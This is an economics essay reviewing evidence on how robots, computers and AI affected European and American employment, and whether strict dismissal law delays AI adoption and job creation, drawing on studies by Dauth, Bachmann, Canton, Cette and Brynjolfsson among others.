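Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,562 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994. They compared workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot growth with workers in one at the 25th. Over the next 20 years, the first group spent 171 more days with their original employer. They worked only about 30 more days in total and earned less, by 8.7 per cent of one year's pay, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Machine operators, whose tasks robots took over most directly, lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay.

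Young people also shifted from apprenticeships towards university. With each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. Losing the chance of a factory job may have led some of them to a better career.

### Unions, cars and training

Dauth and colleagues conclude that strong protection for established workers shifted job losses to the young. Their comparison of regions supports only part of this. Plants kept more of their staff where unions were strong, as expected, but new entrants also lost fewer manufacturing jobs there than in regions with weak unions, and the total loss was about a third as large.

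The difference between the two groups of regions is too uncertain to be strong evidence, and the regions may differ in other ways. Union strength also does not measure dismissal law, which is the same throughout Germany. Dauth and colleagues use it as a proxy for several advantages that established workers may have, including strong works councils, which represent employees within a firm. A works council can agree to depart from a collective pay deal to avoid mass layoffs. In that case, a strong institution makes wages more flexible, which the usual Eurosclerosis argument does not allow for.

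The car industry better explains the new service jobs. Robots in car making and robots in other industries reduced manufacturing employment by similar amounts, 0.44 and 0.47 per cent for each additional robot per thousand workers. Outside manufacturing, employment rose by 0.71 per cent with robots in car making but by only 0.07 per cent with robots in other industries. Without its car plants, Germany might have lost about as many factory jobs and gained far fewer new jobs to offset them.

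Exports may be the reason. A car maker that sells worldwide can win many more customers by cutting its costs, while a firm that already supplies most of a small market cannot. Dauth and colleagues suggest that this made the productivity effect unusually large in German car making. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy, such as computing, cleaning and security, as one would expect if growing manufacturers were the customers.

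Some of the new service jobs may have been existing jobs that moved to a new employer. German firms outsourced more of their work during this period, and a cleaner who moves from a car maker's payroll to a contractor's counts as one job lost in manufacturing and one gained in services. Outsourcing would therefore exaggerate both the losses and the gains.

Three-quarters of the manufacturing workers in the individual data had completed vocational training, which may have made it easier for plants to move them to other tasks. The role of training is harder to assess because Dauth and colleagues observed changes of occupation but not the training that made them possible, and they had no comparable American data.

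Dismissal protection could also have supported service jobs in Germany, contrary to the Eurosclerosis diagnosis. In America, people who lost factory jobs spent less in local shops, which then cut jobs too. Robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany, so local spending probably held up better.

Institutions therefore seem to explain part of who bore the losses in Germany, while cars and exports seem to explain more of where the new jobs came from. A comparison of two countries that differ in so many ways cannot show how much each factor contributed to the gap between Germany and America. But it is evidence against the strong claim that a heavily regulated labour market cannot replace jobs lost to automation.

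### Sixteen European countries

Comparing many countries can separate dismissal law from some of the other differences between them. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) uses labour force surveys from 16 countries between 2000 and 2017. It measures job loss as the chance that an employed person is unemployed a year later, and job finding as the chance that an unemployed person has a job a year later.

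On average, robots slightly reduced job loss and had no clear effect on job finding. In Slovenia, where labour costs were close to the sample average, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the yearly chance of losing a job by 0.07 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 4 per cent, and raised the chance of finding one by about 0.42 points. In countries with high labour costs, including Germany and Denmark, robots reduced the chance of finding a job by about 0.1 points.

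Bachmann and colleagues then divided the countries into those with above-average and below-average employment protection. The first two rows below come directly from their estimates for a country with Slovenia's labour costs. The other two apply the same estimates to a country where labour costs twice as much. The signs and relative sizes of the figures are meaningful, but the units have no simple interpretation.

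| Effect of more robots | Looser dismissal rules | Stricter dismissal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss, Slovenian labour costs | −0.008 | −0.015 |
| Job finding, Slovenian labour costs | +0.013 | +0.009 |
| Job loss, double the labour costs | −0.003 | −0.014 |
| Job finding, double the labour costs | 0.000 | +0.006 |

Robots reduced job loss more where dismissal rules were stricter, at both levels of labour costs. The theory of dismissal costs predicts this direction. The paper's introduction describes the result the other way round, but the direction is clear from the estimates.

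The results for hiring are much less convincing. At Slovenian labour costs, robots increased job finding slightly more in countries with looser rules, but the gap is smaller than the margin of error. At twice those costs, which is closer to the level in richer countries, the order reverses. The study therefore gives some support to the prediction that strict rules reduce job losses after automation, but almost none to the prediction that they reduce hiring.

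The division of countries is also crude. It puts Spain with Denmark among the countries with looser rules, although Spain had some of the strictest rules in Nickell's comparison for 1989 to 1994. The surveys also miss some of the people most likely to be affected. Bachmann and colleagues used unemployed people's last jobs to measure their exposure to robots, which left out people looking for a first job. They also left out people who had stopped looking for work, such as older workers who retired early.

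Labour costs mattered more consistently than dismissal law in these results, and outcomes were generally better where labour was cheaper. This is closer to Giersch's original complaint that expensive labour pushes firms towards processes that destroy jobs, but it is not strong evidence for him. Bachmann and colleagues found similar results when they replaced labour costs with national income per person, so the pattern may reflect other differences between rich and poor countries, such as rich countries building fewer new factories. The effects were also weak in Poland and Slovakia, where labour was cheapest, possibly because firms there could not find enough skilled workers.

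Bachmann and colleagues calculated what employment would have been if robot numbers had stayed at their 2004 level. Compared with that scenario, the additional robots had raised employment by about a million jobs across the 16 countries by 2017. The gain was 2.5 per cent of the working-age population in Slovakia, 0.14 per cent in Germany and 0.09 per cent in Denmark. The published version (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2024) again attributes the gains mainly to fewer people losing their jobs, not to faster hiring.

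The Danish figure does not test flexicurity, because the calculation applies the same estimates to every country and varies only inputs such as robot numbers and labour costs. It therefore cannot reflect anything special about how Danish employers behave. The study also did not compare countries by how generous their unemployment benefits were, so the other half of the Eurosclerosis diagnosis remains untested.

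Its results for unions contradict the German study's. Robots had better effects on both job loss and job finding in countries where collective agreements covered fewer workers. But these countries included Slovakia and the Czech Republic, where robot numbers grew fastest, and Bachmann and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of low coverage from that of fast robot growth. They also count Germany as a country with low coverage. Collective bargaining may well affect how firms adjust to automation, but these two studies do not establish whether it helps or hinders job creation.

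Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, compared 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that more robots were associated with lower employment in routine work, though less so in industries more exposed to AI. But the study divides the number of robots by employment in the same year, so robot density rises whenever employment falls, even if the number of robots stays the same. Bachmann and colleagues avoided this by always dividing by employment in 1995. Mammadov's measure of AI exposure is also fixed for each industry, so it reflects the kind of work people did and doesn't show whether firms had begun to use AI. The study compares western with central and eastern Europe, but those regions differ in far more than their labour laws.

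### Inside the firms that automated

When Dutch firms automated, more of their workers left, while German plants that automated kept their staff. The Dutch requirement for outside approval of every dismissal was therefore not enough to keep workers in their jobs.

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, used a direct measure of Dutch firms' automation spending. Firms tend to spend heavily in one year and little in the years around it, so the researchers could compare workers' outcomes before and after these bursts. The data cover all private industries outside finance, and a 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues gives the period as 2000 to 2016.

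That draft put the average loss over five years at 10 per cent of one year's earnings, or about five weeks' pay. An earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019), had put it at 11 per cent. Workers lost earnings because they spent fewer days in work, while Bessen and colleagues found little change in wage rates. Older workers and those with long service lost most. The published version also reports larger losses in smaller firms, which may have fewer other tasks to offer people.

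On average, unemployment and other benefits made up for only part of the lost earnings. People who left therefore still had a financial reason to find work, although any one person's situation could differ greatly from the average. The Dutch results cannot show whether lower benefits would have brought people back to work sooner, because everyone in the study came under the same national system.

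Bessen and colleagues also compared their results with research on mass layoffs and found that automation affected workers more gradually and displaced far fewer of them than mass layoffs did. That may help explain how departures could rise under strict dismissal rules, since a firm that sheds labour slowly can rely more on resignations and early retirement. The rise in departures still counts against any simple account in which dismissal costs keep people in their jobs.

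The German and Dutch studies also differed in what they measured. Dauth and colleagues studied manufacturing robots at the level of whole industries, while the Dutch study covered many kinds of automation at the level of the firms that bought it. Either difference could matter as much to the results as the law.

The workers who lost out also differed between countries. Older workers bore more of the losses in the Netherlands, and Bachmann and colleagues found that robots made it harder for people over 55 to find work in most of the 16 countries they studied. In Germany, the main change was that fewer young people started work in manufacturing. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Dutch study followed people who already had jobs and so could not count the young people whom firms never hired.

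Firms that automate often grow faster than others, but automation may not be the reason. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster in both employment and revenue than those that did not, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. This timing suggests that successful firms automate and then hire more slowly, so a simple comparison of the two kinds of firm could wrongly suggest that automation creates jobs.

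France, which has strict dismissal rules, provides a more favourable example. According to Bachmann and colleagues, Domini and co-authors (2021) found that bursts of automation in French manufacturing firms were associated with fewer departures and more hiring. Dismissal costs did not stop these firms from taking on workers.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French firms that adopted robots grew while their competitors shrank. If adopters add 100 jobs because robots let them undercut other firms, and those firms lose 120, a study of adopters alone would report 100 new jobs, although the industry has 20 fewer. Studies of regions or whole industries include the losses at competitors, which is a good reason to give them more weight when estimating the effect on total employment.

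Newer European evidence again points to fewer job losses and no increase in hiring. Lamperti, Lavoratori and Castellani (2025), in *Restructuring and layoffs in the Industry 4.0 era*, examined 1,888 manufacturing firms in 19 countries between 2013 and 2020. Firms more exposed to advanced robots, 3D printing and networks of connected machines were less likely to restructure. When they did restructure, they were more likely to cut part of the workforce than to close, and they laid off fewer people. Exposure had no significant link with new hiring.

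These firms may have been healthier to begin with. Lamperti and colleagues did not observe which firms had bought the technologies, so they estimated exposure from how common the technologies were in an industry and how much capital each firm had per worker. A firm with more capital per worker may be less likely to close whether or not it uses robots.

Studies of car-plant closures in Australia and Belgium found that people from routine jobs with few digital skills had more difficulty finding new work. This supports Ljungqvist and Sargent's claim that technology can reduce the value of displaced workers' skills, but it does not test their claim that generous benefits then keep those workers unemployed for longer.

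### Did computers have the same effect?

Robots are used mostly in factories, so computers may be a closer precedent for AI in offices. The evidence on computers is thinner but generally less worrying. The Dutch workers who lost earnings after automation suffered no such losses when their firms invested in computers. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effects on employment or wages from information technology other than robots.

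German regions with more predicted investment in computers and communications equipment had slower employment growth. But Dauth and colleagues included this investment only to separate its effect from that of robots, and did not investigate whether it caused the slower growth. They cite Zator's (2019) study of robots, software and databases, which suggests that new technology reduces employment in manufacturing but raises it in finance, computing and other services.

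Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2021) provide the broadest European evidence. They studied technologies that replace routine tasks, including much office software as well as machinery. As Bachmann and colleagues report, higher sales and extra spending in other industries together created more jobs than the technologies displaced, so employment rose overall.

This is the productivity effect in European labour markets, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that growth there did not lead to jobs. But the result doesn't show that regulation was harmless, because it doesn't compare Europe with a less regulated economy. Employment might have risen further or faster under looser rules.

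Computers and robots may have affected employment differently because firms used them differently. A firm that gave a clerk a spreadsheet usually still needed the clerk, while a welding robot did all of a welder's main task. AI could either assist workers or take over their main tasks, so its effect on jobs is hard to predict from the label "AI" alone.

### How long did the new jobs take?

None of these studies measured the job-creation lag, the time between a productivity gain and the jobs it leads to. Most measured the net change in employment over a long period. Dauth and colleagues compared 1994 with 2014 and wrote in their introduction that productivity gains create jobs elsewhere "sooner or later".

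Suppose two regions each lose 100 factory jobs in 1996. One gains 100 service jobs in 1998, and the other gains them in 2012. By 2014, both have as many jobs as they would have had without robots, so a study of the whole period would find no effect in either. But the first region went without 100 jobs for two years and the second for 16, a difference of 1,400 years of work. Slow job creation of the kind the Eurosclerosis diagnosis describes could therefore have occurred in Germany without affecting the main result.

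One check by Dauth and colleagues gives a hint that job gains in services did not lag behind job losses in manufacturing. When they ended the period in 2007 instead of 2014, each additional robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.13 per cent and raised employment elsewhere by 0.40 per cent. The gains in services were thus at least as visible as the losses in manufacturing after 13 years. Both estimates are imprecise, and the gains could still have lagged by several years within that period.

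Bachmann and colleagues used yearly data to estimate how robots in one year affected job loss and job finding in the next. They did not trace how the effects developed over several years, or when the robots raised productivity. Graetz and Michaels (2018), whose work Dauth and colleagues discuss, measured both productivity and employment across countries and industries. They found higher productivity and no change in total employment, but this is also a net result and does not show when the new jobs appeared.

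The Dutch study comes closest, because it dates each firm's automation and follows workers for five years afterwards. But it measures how soon people lost work, not how soon other firms created jobs as a result. To measure that, researchers would have to date the productivity gain in each industry, then track vacancies and hiring year by year in that industry and in those that supply it or sell to the same customers. They would have to do this in countries with different dismissal rules and benefits to learn whether either delays job creation.

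## Whether strict dismissal law delays the adoption of AI

If strict dismissal law makes firms slower to adopt AI, the jobs that follow from its productivity gains will also come later, even if employers hire just as readily once those gains arrive. Schoefer suspects a delay of this kind in his restatement of Eurosclerosis, and the first estimates for AI itself came out in 2026.

### Which countries use AI most

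Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of the AI technologies on a list that includes text mining, speech recognition and machine learning. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the answers to compare 24 industries across the EU. The share of firms using at least three of the listed technologies rose from about 3 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent in 2025. In 2025 the share was above 20 per cent in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, and below 10 per cent in France, Italy, Greece, Latvia and Estonia.

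Denmark ranks near the top and France and Italy near the bottom, as the Eurosclerosis diagnosis would predict. The other leaders fit less well. Swedish and Finnish employers need consultation or authorisation for even a single economic dismissal. Belgium was in Nickell's strictest group in the early 1990s and did not loosen its rules later, when other euro-area countries did.

Denmark and Belgium both rank high, although Denmark's unemployment benefits are among the most generous and Belgium's long had no time limit. The ranking therefore shows no sign that generous benefits hold back AI, but it cannot separate the effect of benefits from other differences between the countries. Researchers have focused on dismissal law.

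### The European Commission's estimate

In *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), Erik Canton, an economist at the European Commission, makes the most direct case that dismissal law delays AI adoption. He took a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond and matched each firm to the OECD's score for its country's rules on collective dismissal. His Dutch-language article, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), gives the main results for 12,096 firms. The table shows the change in a firm's chance of using each technology, in percentage points.

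| | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules on collective dismissal (one unit) | −9.5 | −1.9, not distinguishable from zero | −9.9 |
| Being a start-up | +17.1 | +9.8 | +9.3 |
| Being a fast-growing firm | +3.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

If one unit is one point on the OECD's 0-to-6 scale, a firm with a 30 per cent chance of using AI would have about a 20 per cent chance in a country one point stricter. The comparison allows for differences in productivity, industry, size, exports and how easily firms find skilled staff.

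Canton's explanation is that AI changes who does what, so a firm that adopts it may have to retrain people, rearrange departments and end some jobs. Cloud computing mostly replaces the firm's own servers and leaves its staff where they were. In his model, the cost of reorganising raises the productivity a firm needs before AI is worth having. A simple version is

lowest output per worker at which AI pays = (installation cost + restructuring cost, both per worker) ÷ gain from AI as a share of output.

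Suppose AI brings a gain worth 10 per cent of output and costs €5,000 per worker to install. Adoption is then profitable for any firm that produces more than €50,000 per worker. If the firm must also dismiss one worker in ten, at a cost of €30,000 each, that adds €3,000 per worker and raises the threshold to €80,000. Firms that produce between €50,000 and €80,000 per worker would therefore adopt AI in a country where dismissal costs nothing, but not in one where it costs €30,000.

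In the model, even a very productive firm may not adopt AI if restructuring costs rise with firm size. In the example, when each job ended costs €60,000, a firm needs output of €110,000 per worker to adopt AI. A large firm facing that cost and producing €100,000 per worker would therefore not adopt it, while a small firm producing €85,000 and paying the lower cost would.

The threshold also implies that strict dismissal law delays adoption rather than preventing it permanently. Once AI improves enough to bring a gain of 16 per cent, the stricter country's threshold falls from €80,000 to €50,000, the other country's starting point. That takes two years if the gain grows by three percentage points a year, and one year if it grows by six. Faster progress in AI should therefore shorten the delay caused by a given dismissal cost.

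### Why digital security is a problem for this explanation

Strict dismissal law is linked slightly more strongly to lower use of digital security than to lower use of AI. On Canton's reasoning, the link for security should be as weak as it is for cloud computing, because a firm that installs better protection against hackers rarely has to reorganise its workforce or dismiss anyone. Firms that use AI may need more security, but so may firms that use the cloud. It seems more likely that firms in strict countries differ in some other way, such as the quality of their management, that lowers their use of both AI and security.

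This is hard to rule out with the survey, because dismissal law varies only between countries. Every Italian firm has the same score, so the comparison depends on a few dozen countries at most, however many firms answered. Canton's method accounts for the similarity of firms within a country when estimating the margin of error, but it cannot separate the effect of dismissal law from the effects of other things that strict countries have in common.

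His results by firm size are more persuasive. Large firms use AI more than small ones, and the difference is greater where dismissal rules are looser. AI use among small and medium-sized firms varies much less between countries. A national reluctance to try new technology would not produce this pattern if it affected all firms equally. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that large firms can avoid the difficulty of dismissing workers by moving them to other tasks. Still, large Danish and Italian firms may differ in age, ownership and management as well as in the law they face.

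Canton also points to start-ups, which have few established staff to reorganise and are much more likely to use AI. But start-ups are also more likely to use cloud computing and digital security. More than half of their lead in AI use could reflect a general readiness to buy new technology.

### What restructuring costs

Canton takes his figures on the cost of restructuring from Coatanlem and Coste, who worked them out from company accounts. In May 2024, for example, the German chipmaker Infineon announced 500 job cuts in Germany and reported costs of €140 million, or €280,000 per job. Its average gross salary was €67,000, so ending each job cost about 4.2 years' pay. Coatanlem and Coste did the same calculation for listed companies that cut more than 100 jobs, dropped the cases they did not trust, and gave larger restructurings more weight in each country's average.

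| Country | Cost per job, in years of average salary | Plans used |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5.3 | 12 |
| Italy | 4.3 | 16 |
| France | 3.2 | 15 |
| Germany | 2.6 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 2.6 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 13 |
| Sweden | 0.8 | 16 |
| United States | 0.6 | 22 |
| Denmark | 0.3 | 10 |

Differences this large could easily affect whether a firm adopts AI. Suppose AI could take over a job that pays €60,000 a year and save the firm €50,000 a year after the cost of the AI. The savings would cover the cost of ending the job in about nine months at the American figure, three years at the German one and five at the Italian one. A manager who expects AI tools to change completely within two years might not replace the job in Germany or Italy.

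The individual figures are much less reliable than they look in the table. Novo Nordisk and several other large Danish companies cut jobs without reporting any restructuring costs, and Coatanlem and Coste counted those plans as free. In Spain the cost ranged from two months' salary at Holaluz, a small energy company, to 157 months at Vodafone. The Italian average, which is based largely on banks and former state utilities, is about twice what Coatanlem and Coste had seen in their own business careers. Dividing by the company's average salary also exaggerates the cost if the people who leave earn more than their colleagues.

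Errors like these probably cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between Denmark and Italy, but they make it unwise to rank Spain against Italy or France. The figures also reflect union strength as well as the law, because companies often pay for voluntary departures to avoid a fight in court or with a union, and the amount depends on how strong the union is. Sweden's low figure shows that a country can have demanding procedures without high costs.

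### Comparing industries within a country

Cette and colleagues avoid some of the problems of comparing countries by comparing industries within each one. Anything that affects all of a country's industries equally drops out of the comparison. They reason that dismissal rules should matter most in industries where jobs turn over quickly, so strict law should hold back AI more in those industries than in stable ones. They rank industries by American turnover rates, which European law is unlikely to have influenced.

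In the 15 countries with full data, firms in high-turnover industries were less likely to use at least three of the AI technologies on Eurostat's list where hiring and firing rules were strict. But strict rules had no clear link with the share of firms that used no AI. Both results also appeared in the figures for 2025 alone, although the first was less certain.

This suggests that dismissal law affects how extensively firms use AI more than whether they try it. An accounts department can start using a chatbot to draft reminders without changing anyone's job. If the firm then connects AI to the department's invoices, payments and customer queries, the department may have more clerks than it needs. Canton's question about whether a firm uses AI would get the same answer in both cases.

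The choice of industries is open to question, however. Where people change jobs often, a firm can shrink by not replacing those who leave, so dismissal law could matter less there. Bassanini and Garnero rank industries by how much they rely on layoffs, which is closer to the theory. Cette and colleagues got similar results with other rankings, but none of those rankings isolates layoffs. Their measure of the law also includes rules on temporary contracts, so the result may not be due to dismissal rules alone.

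### Skills, management and age

The same study gives other reasons why some countries use less AI. Industries that had invested more in computer training and specialists, or in management, used AI more extensively. Unlike strict dismissal law, these investments were also clearly linked to fewer firms using no AI. The link with investment in management was much stronger in 2025 than over the whole period.

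Firms' own explanations suggest the same. On average, close to a fifth said they did not use AI for reasons such as lacking expertise or suitable data, having incompatible equipment, or seeing no use for it. About a tenth mentioned legal, ethical or privacy worries, and 4 per cent mentioned cost. Low use was more clearly linked to legal and ethical worries up to 2024, and to a lack of skills, data and compatible systems in 2025. But the survey did not offer the cost of dismissals as an answer, so managers worried about it could not say so directly.

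Firms also used AI more in industries with many workers aged 25 to 49 than in those with more younger or older workers. The pattern was weaker in the industries most exposed to AI, so age is a poor explanation for slow adoption in industries such as software or publishing. Regulation outside the labour market may also affect adoption. Cette and colleagues found less use of AI in industries that depend on suppliers sheltered from competition, such as energy, telecoms and business services.

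The comparison between industries allowed for all these factors and still found a link, so dismissal law cannot be ruled harmless. But cheaper dismissal would leave many of the obstacles in place, such as a lack of staff who understand AI.

### Computers, robots and the opposite prediction

AI has been in wide use for only a short time, so evidence from earlier technologies is useful. *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind, 2016) studies the spread of computers and communications technology from the mid-1990s. These technologies made firms' results more uneven, with some gaining a great deal and others very little.

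Suppose a safe technology earns a firm 10, while a risky one earns 50 or loses 50 with equal probability. If the firm can close a failed project at no cost, the risky technology is worth 25 on average. If closing it costs 20, the average falls to 15. If closing it costs 40, the average falls to 5, so the firm chooses the safe technology.

As this reasoning predicts, Bartelsman and colleagues found that risky sectors were smaller and their productivity grew more slowly in countries with strict dismissal law. In their model, raising the cost of shedding workers in the United States from one month's output to the European level of five months lowers economy-wide productivity by about 8 per cent. That is a large effect, though it comes from a simulation. Many AI projects are similarly risky, since a firm often cannot tell in advance whether a tool will work well enough to justify reorganising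 a department around it.

Researchers disagree about whether strict dismissal law slows or speeds the adoption of robots. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) compared 18 European countries and the United States between 2006 and 2016 and found that industries added fewer robots per worker where dismissal law was stricter. The difference came from limits on the grounds for dismissal and other substantive restrictions rather than from purely procedural rules. Similarly, Bassanini and Garnero found that reinstatement rules reduced turnover more than procedural rules did.

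*Labor Services At Will* (Presidente 2017), a draft paper on 14 countries, found that stricter dismissal law led firms to use more robots. A firm that cannot easily lay off workers in a slump has a reason to prefer machines, which it can switch off. The effect was largest in industries where business rises and falls sharply, as one would expect from this explanation.

Presidente offered a second reason in a later paper, *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2022). A car maker that has spent heavily on presses it cannot resell is vulnerable to a strike, and workers can use that to demand higher pay. Robots reduce this vulnerability. Countries with strong unions and constitutional protection for labour rights installed more robots, especially in industries with a lot of money tied up in such equipment. But union strength and constitutional protection measure workers' bargaining power, so this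 finding does not show what effect dismissal law has.

Traverso and colleagues compare countries whose laws hardly changed, so their study has the same weakness as Canton's. Presidente's 2017 test is better designed in this respect, because it compares countries before and after they changed their laws. But European governments rarely made large changes to the rules for permanent staff in the 2000s and early 2010s, so Presidente had few reforms to study.

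The two sides agree more than their main findings suggest. Traverso and colleagues found that the negative link was weaker in industries that use a lot of capital and disappeared in those that use the most. Strict law can make any investment riskier, but it can also make replacing workers more attractive. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the industry.

AI fits neither case neatly. A firm that rents AI by the month has little money tied up in it, so a strike threatens the firm less than it would a car maker. But the firm can also buy more AI in a busy month and cancel it in a bad one, which makes AI more attractive as an alternative to filling a vacancy. If strict law encourages firms to use AI instead of hiring but discourages them from automating the work of their present staff, the two effects partly cancel out in any count of firms that use AI. A small overall difference in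 adoption could therefore be the result of two large, opposing effects.

### Cheaper processes or new products

Dismissal law may also influence what firms use a new technology for. Manera and Uccioli studied manufacturing in 18 European countries from 2000 to 2016 in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (2024). Five of the countries (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden) greatly loosened their rules on temporary work. Afterwards, the share of innovating firms that introduced new products rose by 10 percentage points, and the share that only changed their production processes fell by the same amount. The total amount of innovation hardly changed.

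Firms often change their processes to save labour. Among innovating firms that considered lower labour costs very important, 80 per cent had changed their processes, compared with 48 per cent of those that considered them irrelevant. The result therefore supports Giersch's complaint that rigid labour markets made European firms look for cheaper processes instead of new products.

It is indirect evidence about dismissal law, because the reforms made temporary workers easier to use but left permanent staff with much the same protection, and it covers only five countries. But if the result carries over to AI, two countries could adopt it equally fast and still end up with different numbers of jobs. Adoption figures alone would not distinguish an insurer that uses AI to process the same claims with fewer people from one that uses it to cover risks that were previously too expensive to assess,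 and which may have to hire as a result.

### The case for secure jobs

Trade unions reject the claim that dismissal law is to blame for continental Europe's lag in high technology. *Employment Protection Works* (2026), a brief from TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, responds to an OECD report that called strict rules "a potential key reason" for the lag. TUAC attributes the lag to fragmented capital markets, scarce venture capital and weaker links between universities and industry. It adds that countries with very different dismissal rules often have similarly low investment in AI.

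These are good explanations for why more AI companies start and grow in America, but they are less convincing for adoption. A Dutch insurer does not need venture capital to subscribe to an AI service. Canton also argues that access to technology and knowledge can hardly explain why firms in some rich European countries use AI much more than firms in others.

TUAC's argument about learning is more relevant. Some technologies depend on experience and unwritten knowledge, and a firm loses both when people leave. An experienced clerk knows which supplier always sends its invoices twice, and without that knowledge an AI system may pay both. Workers who expect to stay also have more reason to learn skills useful only in that firm, and those who feel safe from dismissal may be more willing to show how AI could do part of their job.

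The Dutch economist Alfred Kleinknecht has long made a similar argument. He thinks high turnover does the most harm in established firms that innovate by building on knowledge gathered over a long time, while start-ups in new fields can cope with it. If that applied to the adoption of AI, large established firms should do relatively well under strict dismissal law. Canton found the reverse, but he measured only whether firms used AI, and job security could do more to help firms use AI well than to help them adopt it.

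*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that European firms needed to invest in software, data or training to get the full productivity gain from AI. This makes TUAC's argument plausible, but it does not establish that strict dismissal law leads to more training.

TUAC goes too far in claiming that dismissal rules contribute nothing to the gap. An OECD study cited in its own brief found that productivity in the affected firms rose by an average of 1 per cent a year in the five years after Italy's 2015 reform. TUAC mentions the study because labour's share of income fell over the same period. That is a fair objection to the reform, but how the gains were shared doesn't show that the old rules had no effect on productivity.

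Strict dismissal law probably slows the deeper uses of AI, particularly in large firms. The evidence that it stops firms from starting to use AI is weak, and no one has yet measured the delay in months or years.

### How late adoption distorts the job-creation lag

Researchers can rarely observe a productivity gain directly, so they may measure the job-creation lag from an earlier event, such as the release of a new AI model or a firm's first use of AI. The measured lag then includes any delay in adoption, which can be mistaken for slow job creation.

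Suppose a Danish and an Italian firm both start using AI in January 2024. The Danish firm reorganises its work around AI by July 2024, and the Italian firm by January 2026. Each firm's productivity then rises, and six months later it hires more people. The new jobs come one year after first use in Denmark and two and a half years after it in Italy, but six months after the productivity gain in both. If strict law mainly limits how extensively firms use AI, as the industry comparison suggests, measuring from first use will make employers in strict countries look slower to create jobs than they are.

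National averages cause a similar error. If firms that adopt AI eventually employ 4 per cent more people, total employment rises by 1.2 per cent in a country where they have 30 per cent of the jobs, and by 0.6 per cent where they have 15 per cent. The employment gain from AI seems half as large in the second country, although adopters there grow at the same rate.

Looking only at firms that have adopted AI solves that problem, but adopters in the strict country may have been more productive to begin with. In the threshold example, they all produce at least €80,000 per worker, while adopters in the other country include firms producing as little as €50,000. The more productive group may well grow faster for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make strict law look better for job creation than it is. A fair comparison therefore needs firms that use AI to a similar extent and were equally productive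 before adopting it. If new jobs still take longer to appear in the stricter country, late adoption cannot be the reason.

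## Output and jobs in AI-exposed sectors since 2022

The United States has some of the weakest dismissal protection in the rich world, and many early adopters of AI are American firms. Partly for those reasons, Moder and Pommer (2026) expect AI to affect employment there earlier than in other large economies, in *AI and the US labour market*, a study for the European Central Bank (ECB). If American jobs are already lagging output in the most AI-exposed sectors, strict dismissal law cannot be the reason.

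### American office jobs stop growing

Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services together produce more than 40 per cent of American GDP and normally add jobs steadily outside recessions. Over the three years to early 2026 they cut jobs on balance, although the economy grew well, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Their output also kept growing, as Levanon points out in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, so output per worker rose unusually fast.

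The size of this gap between output and jobs depends on what one thinks would have happened otherwise. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, projected employment in these sectors forward at its 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year. By early 2026, actual employment was 3 million jobs, or about 8 per cent, below that projection.

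In November 2026 his institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a count of 1.5 million missing jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). This count extended the trend from 2005 to 2019, a period that includes the financial crisis, and it seems to cover somewhat fewer jobs. Small differences in the trend change the count a lot. On a base of 31 million jobs, growth of 1.9 per cent a year instead of 1.4 per cent adds about a million jobs after six years.

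White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, a smaller drop than either count, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing jobs are positions that firms never opened or didn't refill after someone left.

The gap is still widening, and Levanon argues that a temporary cause would have made it shrink. But the gap is measured against a line that rises by 1.9 per cent a year, so it widens whenever employment is flat. The widening therefore shows that employment growth has not resumed, but it is little evidence of the cause.

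### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

There was no sign of widespread job losses in the firms studied. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, their employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

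Among people aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If both groups had started with 100 jobs, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent.

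The 19 per cent figure measures the gap between employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations, not the number of jobs lost. A graduate who becomes a care assistant because no firm is hiring accounts clerks widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2 per cent.

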